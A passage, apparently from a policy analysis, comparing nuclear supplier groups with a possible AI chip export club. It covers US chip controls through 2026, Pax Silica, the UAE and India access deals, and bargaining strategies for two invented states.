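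Belfield describes a possible solution in which auditors send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditors would not see what the chips were computing, so companies could keep their secrets. He wants governments to test such methods in pilot projects first.

For now, sellers do much of the checking on how buyers use AI hardware. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how they will use them and to accept inspections. GZERO Media reports that the inspectors are often local salespeople at Nvidia and Super Micro, who have an interest in selling more. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of working with smugglers. The NSG does not carry out inspections itself, but it can rely on the IAEA, whose inspectors are not involved in selling reactors. An AI club would have to create its own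 inspectorate or persuade a new agency to do the work.

### Private sellers and moving limits

Many of the nuclear and space suppliers in India's case were state companies, whereas the main AI companies are private and lobby against rules that reduce their sales. Export control has dealt with private sellers before, as Westinghouse's part in the Brazilian affair shows, but an AI club would depend on them more.

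Governments can also acquire a financial interest in exports. In 2026 the US government let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China and took 25% of the revenue, according to China Money Network. A government that earns money from an export has a reason to approve it that is unrelated to security. An AI club that charged for export permission would find it much harder than the NSG does to rebut the accusation that it is a cartel, because it would be limiting supply and profiting from the exports it approved.

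AI controls also go out of date faster than nuclear or missile ones. The MTCR still uses the 300 km range it chose in 1987, and a missile with that range is about as dangerous now as it was then. The United States restricted advanced chips in October 2022 and had to tighten its limits a year later, partly because Nvidia was designing products that fell just below them. Several governments have based their rules for AI models on a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in training. If Belfield's projection for 2030 is right, the largest models will by then use 2,000 times that many, and many ordinary models will probably exceed the threshold too.

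A consensus rule would be awkward for an AI club. When one member of the MTCR blocks a change to the missile limits, the controls stay roughly as strict as before, but a blocked change in an AI club would leave the controls covering more ordinary products each year. A member that wanted to keep outsiders back could do so just by refusing to update the list.

### No treaty to appeal to

No treaty gives states a right to AI in the way that Article IV of the NPT gives them a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and none obliges suppliers to control the AI technology they sell. An AI club would therefore have as little legal basis as the MTCR, and its critics would have less treaty text to cite than the Non-Aligned states do. The critics also could not claim to have given anything up in return for access, because no country has promised to forgo advanced AI.

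Governments that object to American chip controls tend to argue from interest or sovereignty. When Washington planned to cap sales to some EU countries, the European Commission replied that they were "an economic opportunity for the U.S., not a security risk". According to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, China's foreign ministry called the American rule of November 2026 economic coercion. A founding document for Belfield's agency would include its duty to share benefits, and outsiders could cite it. Chip suppliers might resist the document for that reason.

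### The tier rule of January 2025

The United States, acting alone, has come closest to grading the world's states for access to AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued shortly before President Joe Biden left office, divided countries into three tiers. AFP's *US Reverses Biden-era Export Controls On Advanced AI Chips* explains that top-tier countries such as Japan and South Korea would have faced no restrictions, while second-tier countries, including Mexico and Portugal, could have bought only a limited number of chips. Adversaries such as China and Russia were already under restrictions. Small orders, such as those from universities, needed no licence.

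The rule also controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models, but not open ones, which anyone could already download. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes the rule's aim as giving the most advanced models and large clusters of chips to buyers and countries that accepted safety and security conditions. This is a rough version of Belfield's exchange, with the US Commerce Department in place of an international agency.

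Unlike members of a supplier group, the countries under the tier rule had no vote. Mexico and Portugal belong to the NSG, where either can block a decision, but under the tier rule they would have had to accept whatever number of chips Washington allowed. The European Commission complained that the rule would downgrade dozens of countries to "second-tier status", as ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports. Chipmakers warned that some of these countries would turn to China instead. In May 2025, days before most of the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration said it would not enforce it.

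A draft rule from early 2026, described in Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, would have graded buyers again, this time by the size of their order. Exporters could have shipped up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips with little delay. Buyers of larger orders would have had to accept on-site inspections by American officials. For 200,000 or more chips in one country, the buyer would also have had to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States, and its government would have had to give security assurances. The inspections and assurances resemble the NSG's conditions of sale, but the NSG has never asked a buyer to invest in the seller's country. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March.

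### Controls in force at the end of 2026

The tier rule stayed on the books, unenforced, until 19 November 2026, when a new American rule replaced it. Reuters reports that the long gap let data centres multiply in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent computing power. The controls at the end of the year were these:

- **Chips for China.** The United States bars sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips, the Blackwell and Rubin series. Since January it has considered the H200 and similar chips case by case, under the policy announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the number sold for use in the United States.
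- **Chinese companies abroad.** Exporters need a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it operates, as Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explain.
- **Listed countries.** About 40 countries already needed licences before November, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new rule added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the risk that buyers there would pass chips on, with an exception for certain American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, except for deals between preapproved companies.
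- **Cloud access.** Exporters need a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Data centres that already exceeded the limit have 90 days to get a licence, until about 17 February 2027.
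- **Model weights.** The United States has dropped the control it introduced in January 2025.

The cloud rule tries to solve the checking problem by requiring data centres to find out who owns their customers. If a data centre will not share enough of this information, the law presumes that the exporter knows the data centre is serving Chinese companies. This covers a gap like the one in early nuclear safeguards, which tracked only the imported item. But officials still learn very little about how customers use the chips they rent.

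These controls are still imposed by one country, the United States. It can largely control the chips alone because Nvidia has no equal, but it needs the Netherlands and Japan to control the machines that make them. Bills in the Senate would compel both countries to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. The United States used its own law in much the same way against India and Russia over the cryogenic engines.

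States on the new list cannot be sure of their position. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department may add more countries, and may downgrade those that tolerate evasion or restrict imports from them. A single government department can change Malaysia's access to chips, whereas the NSG could not withdraw India's exemption without every member's consent. In November, Malaysia was already investigating whether companies had re-exported chips from its territory, and it said it would not let anyone use the country to get around export controls.

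## How an outside state might bargain its way into an AI club

India bargained for three years to get its exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules and has spent ten more asking for a vote in the group. A state outside a future AI club would probably also want both a reliable supply and a say in the rules. The closest thing to such a club today is Pax Silica, a grouping led by the US State Department that covers the AI supply chain from minerals to finished models. States have found it easy to join, but the US Commerce Department still decides who gets chips, so they have to negotiate chip purchases separately.

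### India's ten-week wait for Pax Silica

Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF. Ang's *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (2025) describes the founders as the partners Washington trusts most in AI. India was not among them. In January 2026 the American ambassador said the United States would invite it, and India signed on 20 February, the last day of an AI summit in New Delhi. The Wire reports that it also signed a bilateral addendum with the United States.

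In *India Signs the Pax Silica*, Bhandari (2026) attributes the change mostly to American interests. Washington wants other countries to build their AI on American rather than Chinese technology, and India is a very large country that has not yet settled on either. India had also just reached an interim trade deal whose terms on the origin of goods Bhandari considers arguably the strictest Washington has obtained. In *India joins U.S. ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions*, Roy (2026) links the signing to a wider improvement in relations. India's rules on AI seem to have had little to do with the change.

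Entry was quick partly because the signatories commit themselves to little. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, they "endeavor to provide access" to AI technology to "trusted partners", but they do not define who is trusted or how much access they get. The text contains no admission criteria or voting rule. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* notes that the declaration does not appear to bind anyone as a treaty would. Counts of the signatories by August 2026 vary between 24 and 25.

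India's signature did not protect it from losing access soon afterwards. According to Mint's *India's quest for sovereign AI is off to a splendid start*, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, on 12 June to cut off every foreign national from its two most capable models. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreigners from other users, so it switched the models off for everyone. Washington later lifted the order. Hindustan Times' *After Anthropic curbs, US reassures India on tech access* reports that India's IT secretary, S. Krishnan, said American officials had assured him that access, "once it is provided, will not be cut off". That promise was spoken, and the account of it comes from India. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, said publicly only that the two governments would keep talking.

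Singapore's experience in November was similar. On the 15th, the seven founders, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates issued a further declaration, printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which calls the protection of sensitive technology "a shared endeavor" and proposes five working groups. Although Singapore is a founder and a partner of the United States, the new American chip rule four days later put it under the same licence requirement as its neighbours Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, none of which has signed anything.

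### What the UAE paid for chips

The UAE has bargained over AI chips. It reached an AI partnership with the United States in May 2025, and that November Washington approved the first large sales. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42, the UAE's main AI company, and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

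In July 2026 the United States went much further for the UAE alone. G42 and its cloud division, Core42, can now buy the best chips without a licence, and so can eight American companies building data centres in the country. Other Emirati buyers still need licences for those chips, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026).

The UAE had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. It also gave military help during the war that began in February 2026, carrying out dozens of airstrikes on Iran, intercepting hundreds of missiles and keeping oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, as Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports. The Commerce Department cited both the war and Emirati investment in its official reasons, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*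 (2026). Neither is much evidence of whether chips in the UAE will stay out of the wrong hands. Saudi Arabia is also rich and had received the same approval in November, so money alone probably did not win the UAE its better terms.

Shortly before President Donald Trump took office in 2025, a group including Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser who controls G42, agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family. Democrats call this a major conflict of interest, while the White House denies any conflict. Few governments could copy such a private deal, and a later administration might hold it against a government that did.

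The UAE's new status is also fragile. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) reports that G42 and Core42 lose their licence-free access on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or the Commerce Department renews it. The rule does not define what becoming an American company involves. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become mostly American-owned, which would mean giving up control of a company the chips were meant to build up. Washington can end the UAE's arrangement by letting the deadline pass, whereas India's nuclear exemption has no end date.

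A favour to one state again became an argument for another when Emirati officials lobbied the White House for better treatment. They pointed to India, whose access to American technology had improved after Washington named it a Major Defense Partner in 2016.

### Advantages that few states have

Having a rival in common with the United States helped India and the UAE most. The United States wanted India as a counterweight to China and the UAE as an ally against Iran. A government cannot arrange to have such a rival, and having one is dangerous. The war that helped the UAE get its chips also made it a riskier place to put them. Strikes in March damaged two of Amazon's data-centre zones in the UAE, and Amazon said in September that it could not restore data held in only one zone.

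A powerful sponsor matters just as much. In 2008 the United States had to persuade 44 other governments to exempt India, but it now controls most of the AI chips itself, so an applicant with American support has few other governments to convince. This makes a deal faster, but it leaves the applicant with nobody to appeal to if Washington changes its mind. American companies can help to some extent. Microsoft, which owns part of G42, was one of the eight companies whose own projects in the UAE no longer needed licences.

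A large market has given outside states less bargaining power than one might expect. France and Russia supported India's exemption because they hoped to sell it reactors. But India lost access to Anthropic's Claude models in June with everyone else, even though it is their second-largest market, with 5.8% of use according to Deccan Herald's *Autonomy Imperative*. Brazil and Indonesia have more than 200 million people each, and both went onto the licence list in November. A chip company that can sell everything it makes has little reason to lobby for one more customer. The UAE has far fewer people but could pay for enormous data centres, which suggests that capital helps more than population in this kind of bargaining.

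India's strongest argument in 2005 was that it had built its own nuclear capability, so refusing it reactors no longer achieved much. Hardly any state is in that position with AI. Bhandari rates India as modest in nearly every part of the technology, with its computing power coming from Nvidia and Google chips. But a state can still bargain if it makes one part of the supply chain that others cannot replace. The Netherlands took part in the launch of Pax Silica but did not sign until June 2026. It could probably wait because ASML is Dutch. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe gets less from such assets than it could, because it has no coherent industrial policy for chips.

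### Offers that most states can make

Any government can adopt export controls before anyone requires it to. For AI, that would mean licensing the re-export of chips and requiring data centres to find out who owns their customers. India adopted similar controls on nuclear goods before its NSG exemption, which helped its supporters defend the exemption. In AI, such steps have brought few benefits so far. Malaysia was already investigating re-exports when the United States restricted it. Good controls seem to remove an objection to admitting a state, but they don't give anyone a reason to admit it. Pakistan has roughly this problem in the NSG.

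States can also open data centres to auditors, as G42 and Humain in effect began to do by accepting reporting requirements. India opened its civil nuclear plants to inspectors and kept its military ones closed, but this approach would give less assurance with AI, because a company could train a model in an inspected data centre and then give the army a copy without moving any chips.

Support from other outsiders did little for India. Decades of Non-Aligned criticism left the main nuclear rules in place, and India got its exemption by negotiating separately. Outsiders have mostly bargained alone over AI too. After the June cut-off, French president Emmanuel Macron criticised the restrictions as too nationalist, according to ABP Live's *America's AI Kill Switch And The Quest For Digital Sovereignty*. *National Security vs AI Access* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that France and India were exploring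 closer cooperation. But India stayed in Pax Silica, and the European Union joined it later in June. Each Gulf state is building its own AI infrastructure, although an analyst quoted by EnterpriseAM advises them to treat it as a shared project.

Joint bargaining would help most where companies can choose among many similar sites. If ten countries with cheap electricity all demanded the same share of the computing power built on their land, a company could not get a better offer by going to another of the ten. The ten would then be a cartel in the economic sense, which the nuclear suppliers mostly were not.

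### Four routes

An applicant could ask for an exemption, follow the rules from outside in return for benefits, seek full membership, or help build a rival group.

| Route | Precedent in the supplier groups | Nearest AI example | Drawback for the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | India in the NSG, 2008 | G42's licence-free purchases | No vote, and the terms may expire |
| Adherence with benefits | None, since adherents gain no better access | Belfield's proposal to supply states that regulate large training runs | Members can change the rules without asking |
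| Full membership | India in the MTCR, 2016 | Signing the Pax Silica Declaration | Does not entitle a state to goods |
| Rival group | None that could match the suppliers | Early talks between France and India | Its members would still need chips |

How an outside state chooses to bargain depends heavily on what it already has. In an invented example, Karsa and Tolu both apply to a club that controls chips and admits members by consensus. Karsa has 200 million people, good software engineers and a military AI centre it will never open to outsiders. It cannot make advanced chips, but Washington wants its help against a neighbour. Tolu has no sponsor, but it has three million people, a copper mine and 1,000 megawatts of spare hydroelectric power.

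### Karsa, with engineers and a sponsor

Karsa's quickest route is an exemption like India's. It would open its commercial data centres to auditors, adopt the club's export rules and keep its military centre closed. Critics of India's exemption worried that imported uranium would free domestic uranium for weapons, and the club should worry about the same substitution with chips. Suppose Karsa's businesses use 40,000 chips and its army uses 10,000. If Karsa imports 40,000 new chips for the inspected data centres, it can give the old commercial ones to the army, which then has 50,000, without inspectors seeing a violation. The club could prevent this by putting the existing commercial chips under inspection before allowing any imports.

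To avoid a deadline like the UAE's, Karsa would want the exemption to have no end date and to be withdrawn only by collective decision. The club's members would prefer an expiry date, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group's members lost most of their influence over India once they had exempted it.

Full membership is harder to get, because one member friendly to Karsa's neighbour could block it by asking for more time, as Italy did to India in the MTCR. Karsa could ask for its exemption and its vote together while the members still want access to its market, but that would give an unfriendly member a reason to hold up the chips as well. If Karsa needs chips soon, it would do better to take the exemption first and accept that the vote may take years. It could also ask for something India did not get in 2008, such as a non-voting seat at meetings where members revise the rules.

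Karsa would benefit from a rival group mainly by threatening to turn to it. Karsa's engineers could adapt open models, but they would still need hardware to run them. Bhandari says American controls have left Chinese companies so short of chips and chipmaking equipment that they serve their own market first and turn down customers such as India. While that shortage lasts, Washington would have some reason to doubt that Karsa could leave. The threat would still work better for Karsa than for most countries, because Washington would lose a partner against the neighbour as well as a customer.

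### Tolu, with electricity and copper

Tolu is unlikely to get an exemption as a state. More realistically, an American company would build a data centre there and get the licence itself, as American companies did in the UAE. Tolu would then host thousands of advanced chips but have no right to use them.

So Tolu should bargain for a share of the computing power as well as rent and taxes. If the data centre draws all 1,000 MW and Tolu reserves 5% for its own universities, hospitals and companies, its share is 50 MW. That would run 25,000 chips, assuming each needs about 2 kilowatts including cooling. Tolu, a country of three million people, would then have the use of more than two thirds as many chips as the US government approved for G42 in November 2025.

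Tolu needs to get this into the first contract. Before construction, the company can choose another site, so Tolu cannot ask for much. Afterwards, the company cannot move the building, but it can stop replacing the chips, which will be out of date within a few years. Tolu therefore has less bargaining power than a country with an oil field, where the foreign investor has to stay to get the oil.

Tolu's copper gives it less bargaining power, since club members can buy copper on the world market. Minerals help more when few countries supply them and buyers want to avoid China. Even then, a state may not need to join a club. Indonesia, which has large amounts of nickel and silica sand, remains outside Pax Silica but has its own arrangements with American organisations.

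The Philippines has tried something like Tolu's approach. It joined Pax Silica on 17 April 2026 and set aside about 1,600 hectares for an industrial hub, according to SunStar's *Pax Silica and the Philippines*. It hopes to process its nickel and copper at home instead of exporting them raw. Daily Tribune's *Pax Silica* (2026) raised concerns about reports that foreign staff in the zone might have something like diplomatic immunity, although a Philippine official said negotiators had accepted that the country's investment laws would apply. In November the government had still not signed the framework agreement for the hub, and *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) describes opposition to displacing farming and fishing communities. Before offering land, a government in Tolu's position would be wise to settle whose courts have authority there and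 who has to move.

Tolu might find it easier to join than its size suggests if it applies while the club is recruiting. Costa Rica and Panama were among nine new signatories that Pax Silica announced on a single day in June 2026. Panama's location also matters for shipping, and in August the State Department invited bids for a cargo-checking system that would start there, with up to $50 million available. In November, however, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had received the money (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). A small state that joins early gives up little to become a member, but it should not rely on the expected benefits before receiving them.

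Adherence with benefits would suit Tolu best, if the club offered it. Tolu could keep a public register of its data centres, check who their customers are and let auditors visit. In return, it might get a fixed number of chips each year without individual licences. The NSG and MTCR leave decisions about access to each exporter, but an AI club with few suppliers could coordinate them more easily. The club would risk little by agreeing, since Tolu would only ever want a small number of chips.

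Tolu cannot build a rival group, but it could invite offers from both American and Chinese companies, much as India did with Washington and Moscow in the 1950s. Accepting Chinese equipment, however, might make American officials treat its data centres as a risk. India could recover from annoying one side because it mattered to both, but Tolu might not matter enough to do the same.

### Criteria, votes and vetoes

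Tolu would gain most from published criteria, because it has no sponsor to explain what the members want or to argue its case in private. Without such criteria, even experts may not know what is required. Export control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen language like the clause about G42 and did not know how the company could satisfy it. A company worth billions can hire lawyers to find out, but a small country might give up.

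Supporters of discretion would reply that applicants can meet the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, as Nvidia did when it designed chips just below the American limits. A smuggling hub might pass strong laws and never enforce them. Members also need to weigh intelligence they cannot publish. These are good reasons to let members judge whether an applicant meets a condition, but weaker reasons to keep the condition secret.

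The voting rule probably matters more than the membership criteria. Suppose each member has a 98% chance of agreeing to an application, independently of the others. In a club of ten that decides by consensus, the application succeeds about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). In a club of 48, the size of the NSG, it succeeds only about 38% of the time (0.98⁴⁸). With a two-thirds majority rule, it would almost always succeed. Real governments influence each other, and holdouts often give in, as they did in 2008. But a consensus club still becomes harder to enter as it grows, which gives outside states a reason to apply early.

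A majority vote would remove the power of a single member with an unrelated grievance to block an applicant, but it would also remove the protection that a veto gives a worried minority. In 2008 the sceptics got a duty to consult from the NSG, where each had a veto, but almost nothing from the IAEA's board, where they did not. A majority also cannot make a supplier sell. If the members of an AI club voted to admit a state that Washington distrusted, the United States could still refuse to license chip exports to it.

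One compromise would require new members to win the support of a majority of all members and the agreement of the few states that make essential parts, such as the United States and the Netherlands. Under that rule, Italy could not have held up India's admission, but the United States could have. The rule would treat members less equally than consensus does, but it would reflect who controls the supply. A club that kept consensus could still require objectors to give reasons and, as the MTCR did with India, set them a deadline.

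### Whether rewarding capability encourages states to build it

India got better terms than states that had given up the bomb, and an AI club could repeat the problem by offering the best terms to the states that are hardest to exclude. Suppose access is worth 100 to an applicant and admitting it is worth 20 to the club. They bargain over the applicant's concessions and split evenly what they gain over having no deal. An applicant with no alternative gives up 40 in concessions and ends up with 60. If it first builds an AI industry that would be worth 40 to it outside the club, it gives up only 20 and ends up with 80. The applicant would therefore gain from spending anything less than 20 on that industry, even if it never meant to rely on it.

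Fixed terms would remove this incentive. If every applicant had to give up the same 40 in concessions, the state with its own industry would still join, since joining would leave it with 60 and staying out with 40, but it would have gained nothing by building that industry. But a state whose own industry is worth 70 would refuse the fixed terms, and the club would get nothing, when it could have gained 25 by making an exception. The NSG's members faced roughly that choice over India in 2005 and made the exception.

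Refusing capable states can also encourage them to build the technology themselves. Deccan Herald argues that each denial since 1974 eventually pushed India to do so, and draws the same lesson from the June cut-off. India's slow but successful work on a cryogenic engine supports this. A club that refuses everyone may therefore eventually face as many independent AI programmes as one that rewards them.

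No state has left the NPT to copy India, which is some reassurance. But a state can build an AI industry without the treaty breach and risk of sanctions that come with building a bomb, and it can sell the results. Most governments that can afford an AI industry will want one whatever the club does. The club would have more influence over which skills they develop. It could give better terms to states that learn to test models for dangerous abilities or trace smuggled chips than to states that train the largest models.
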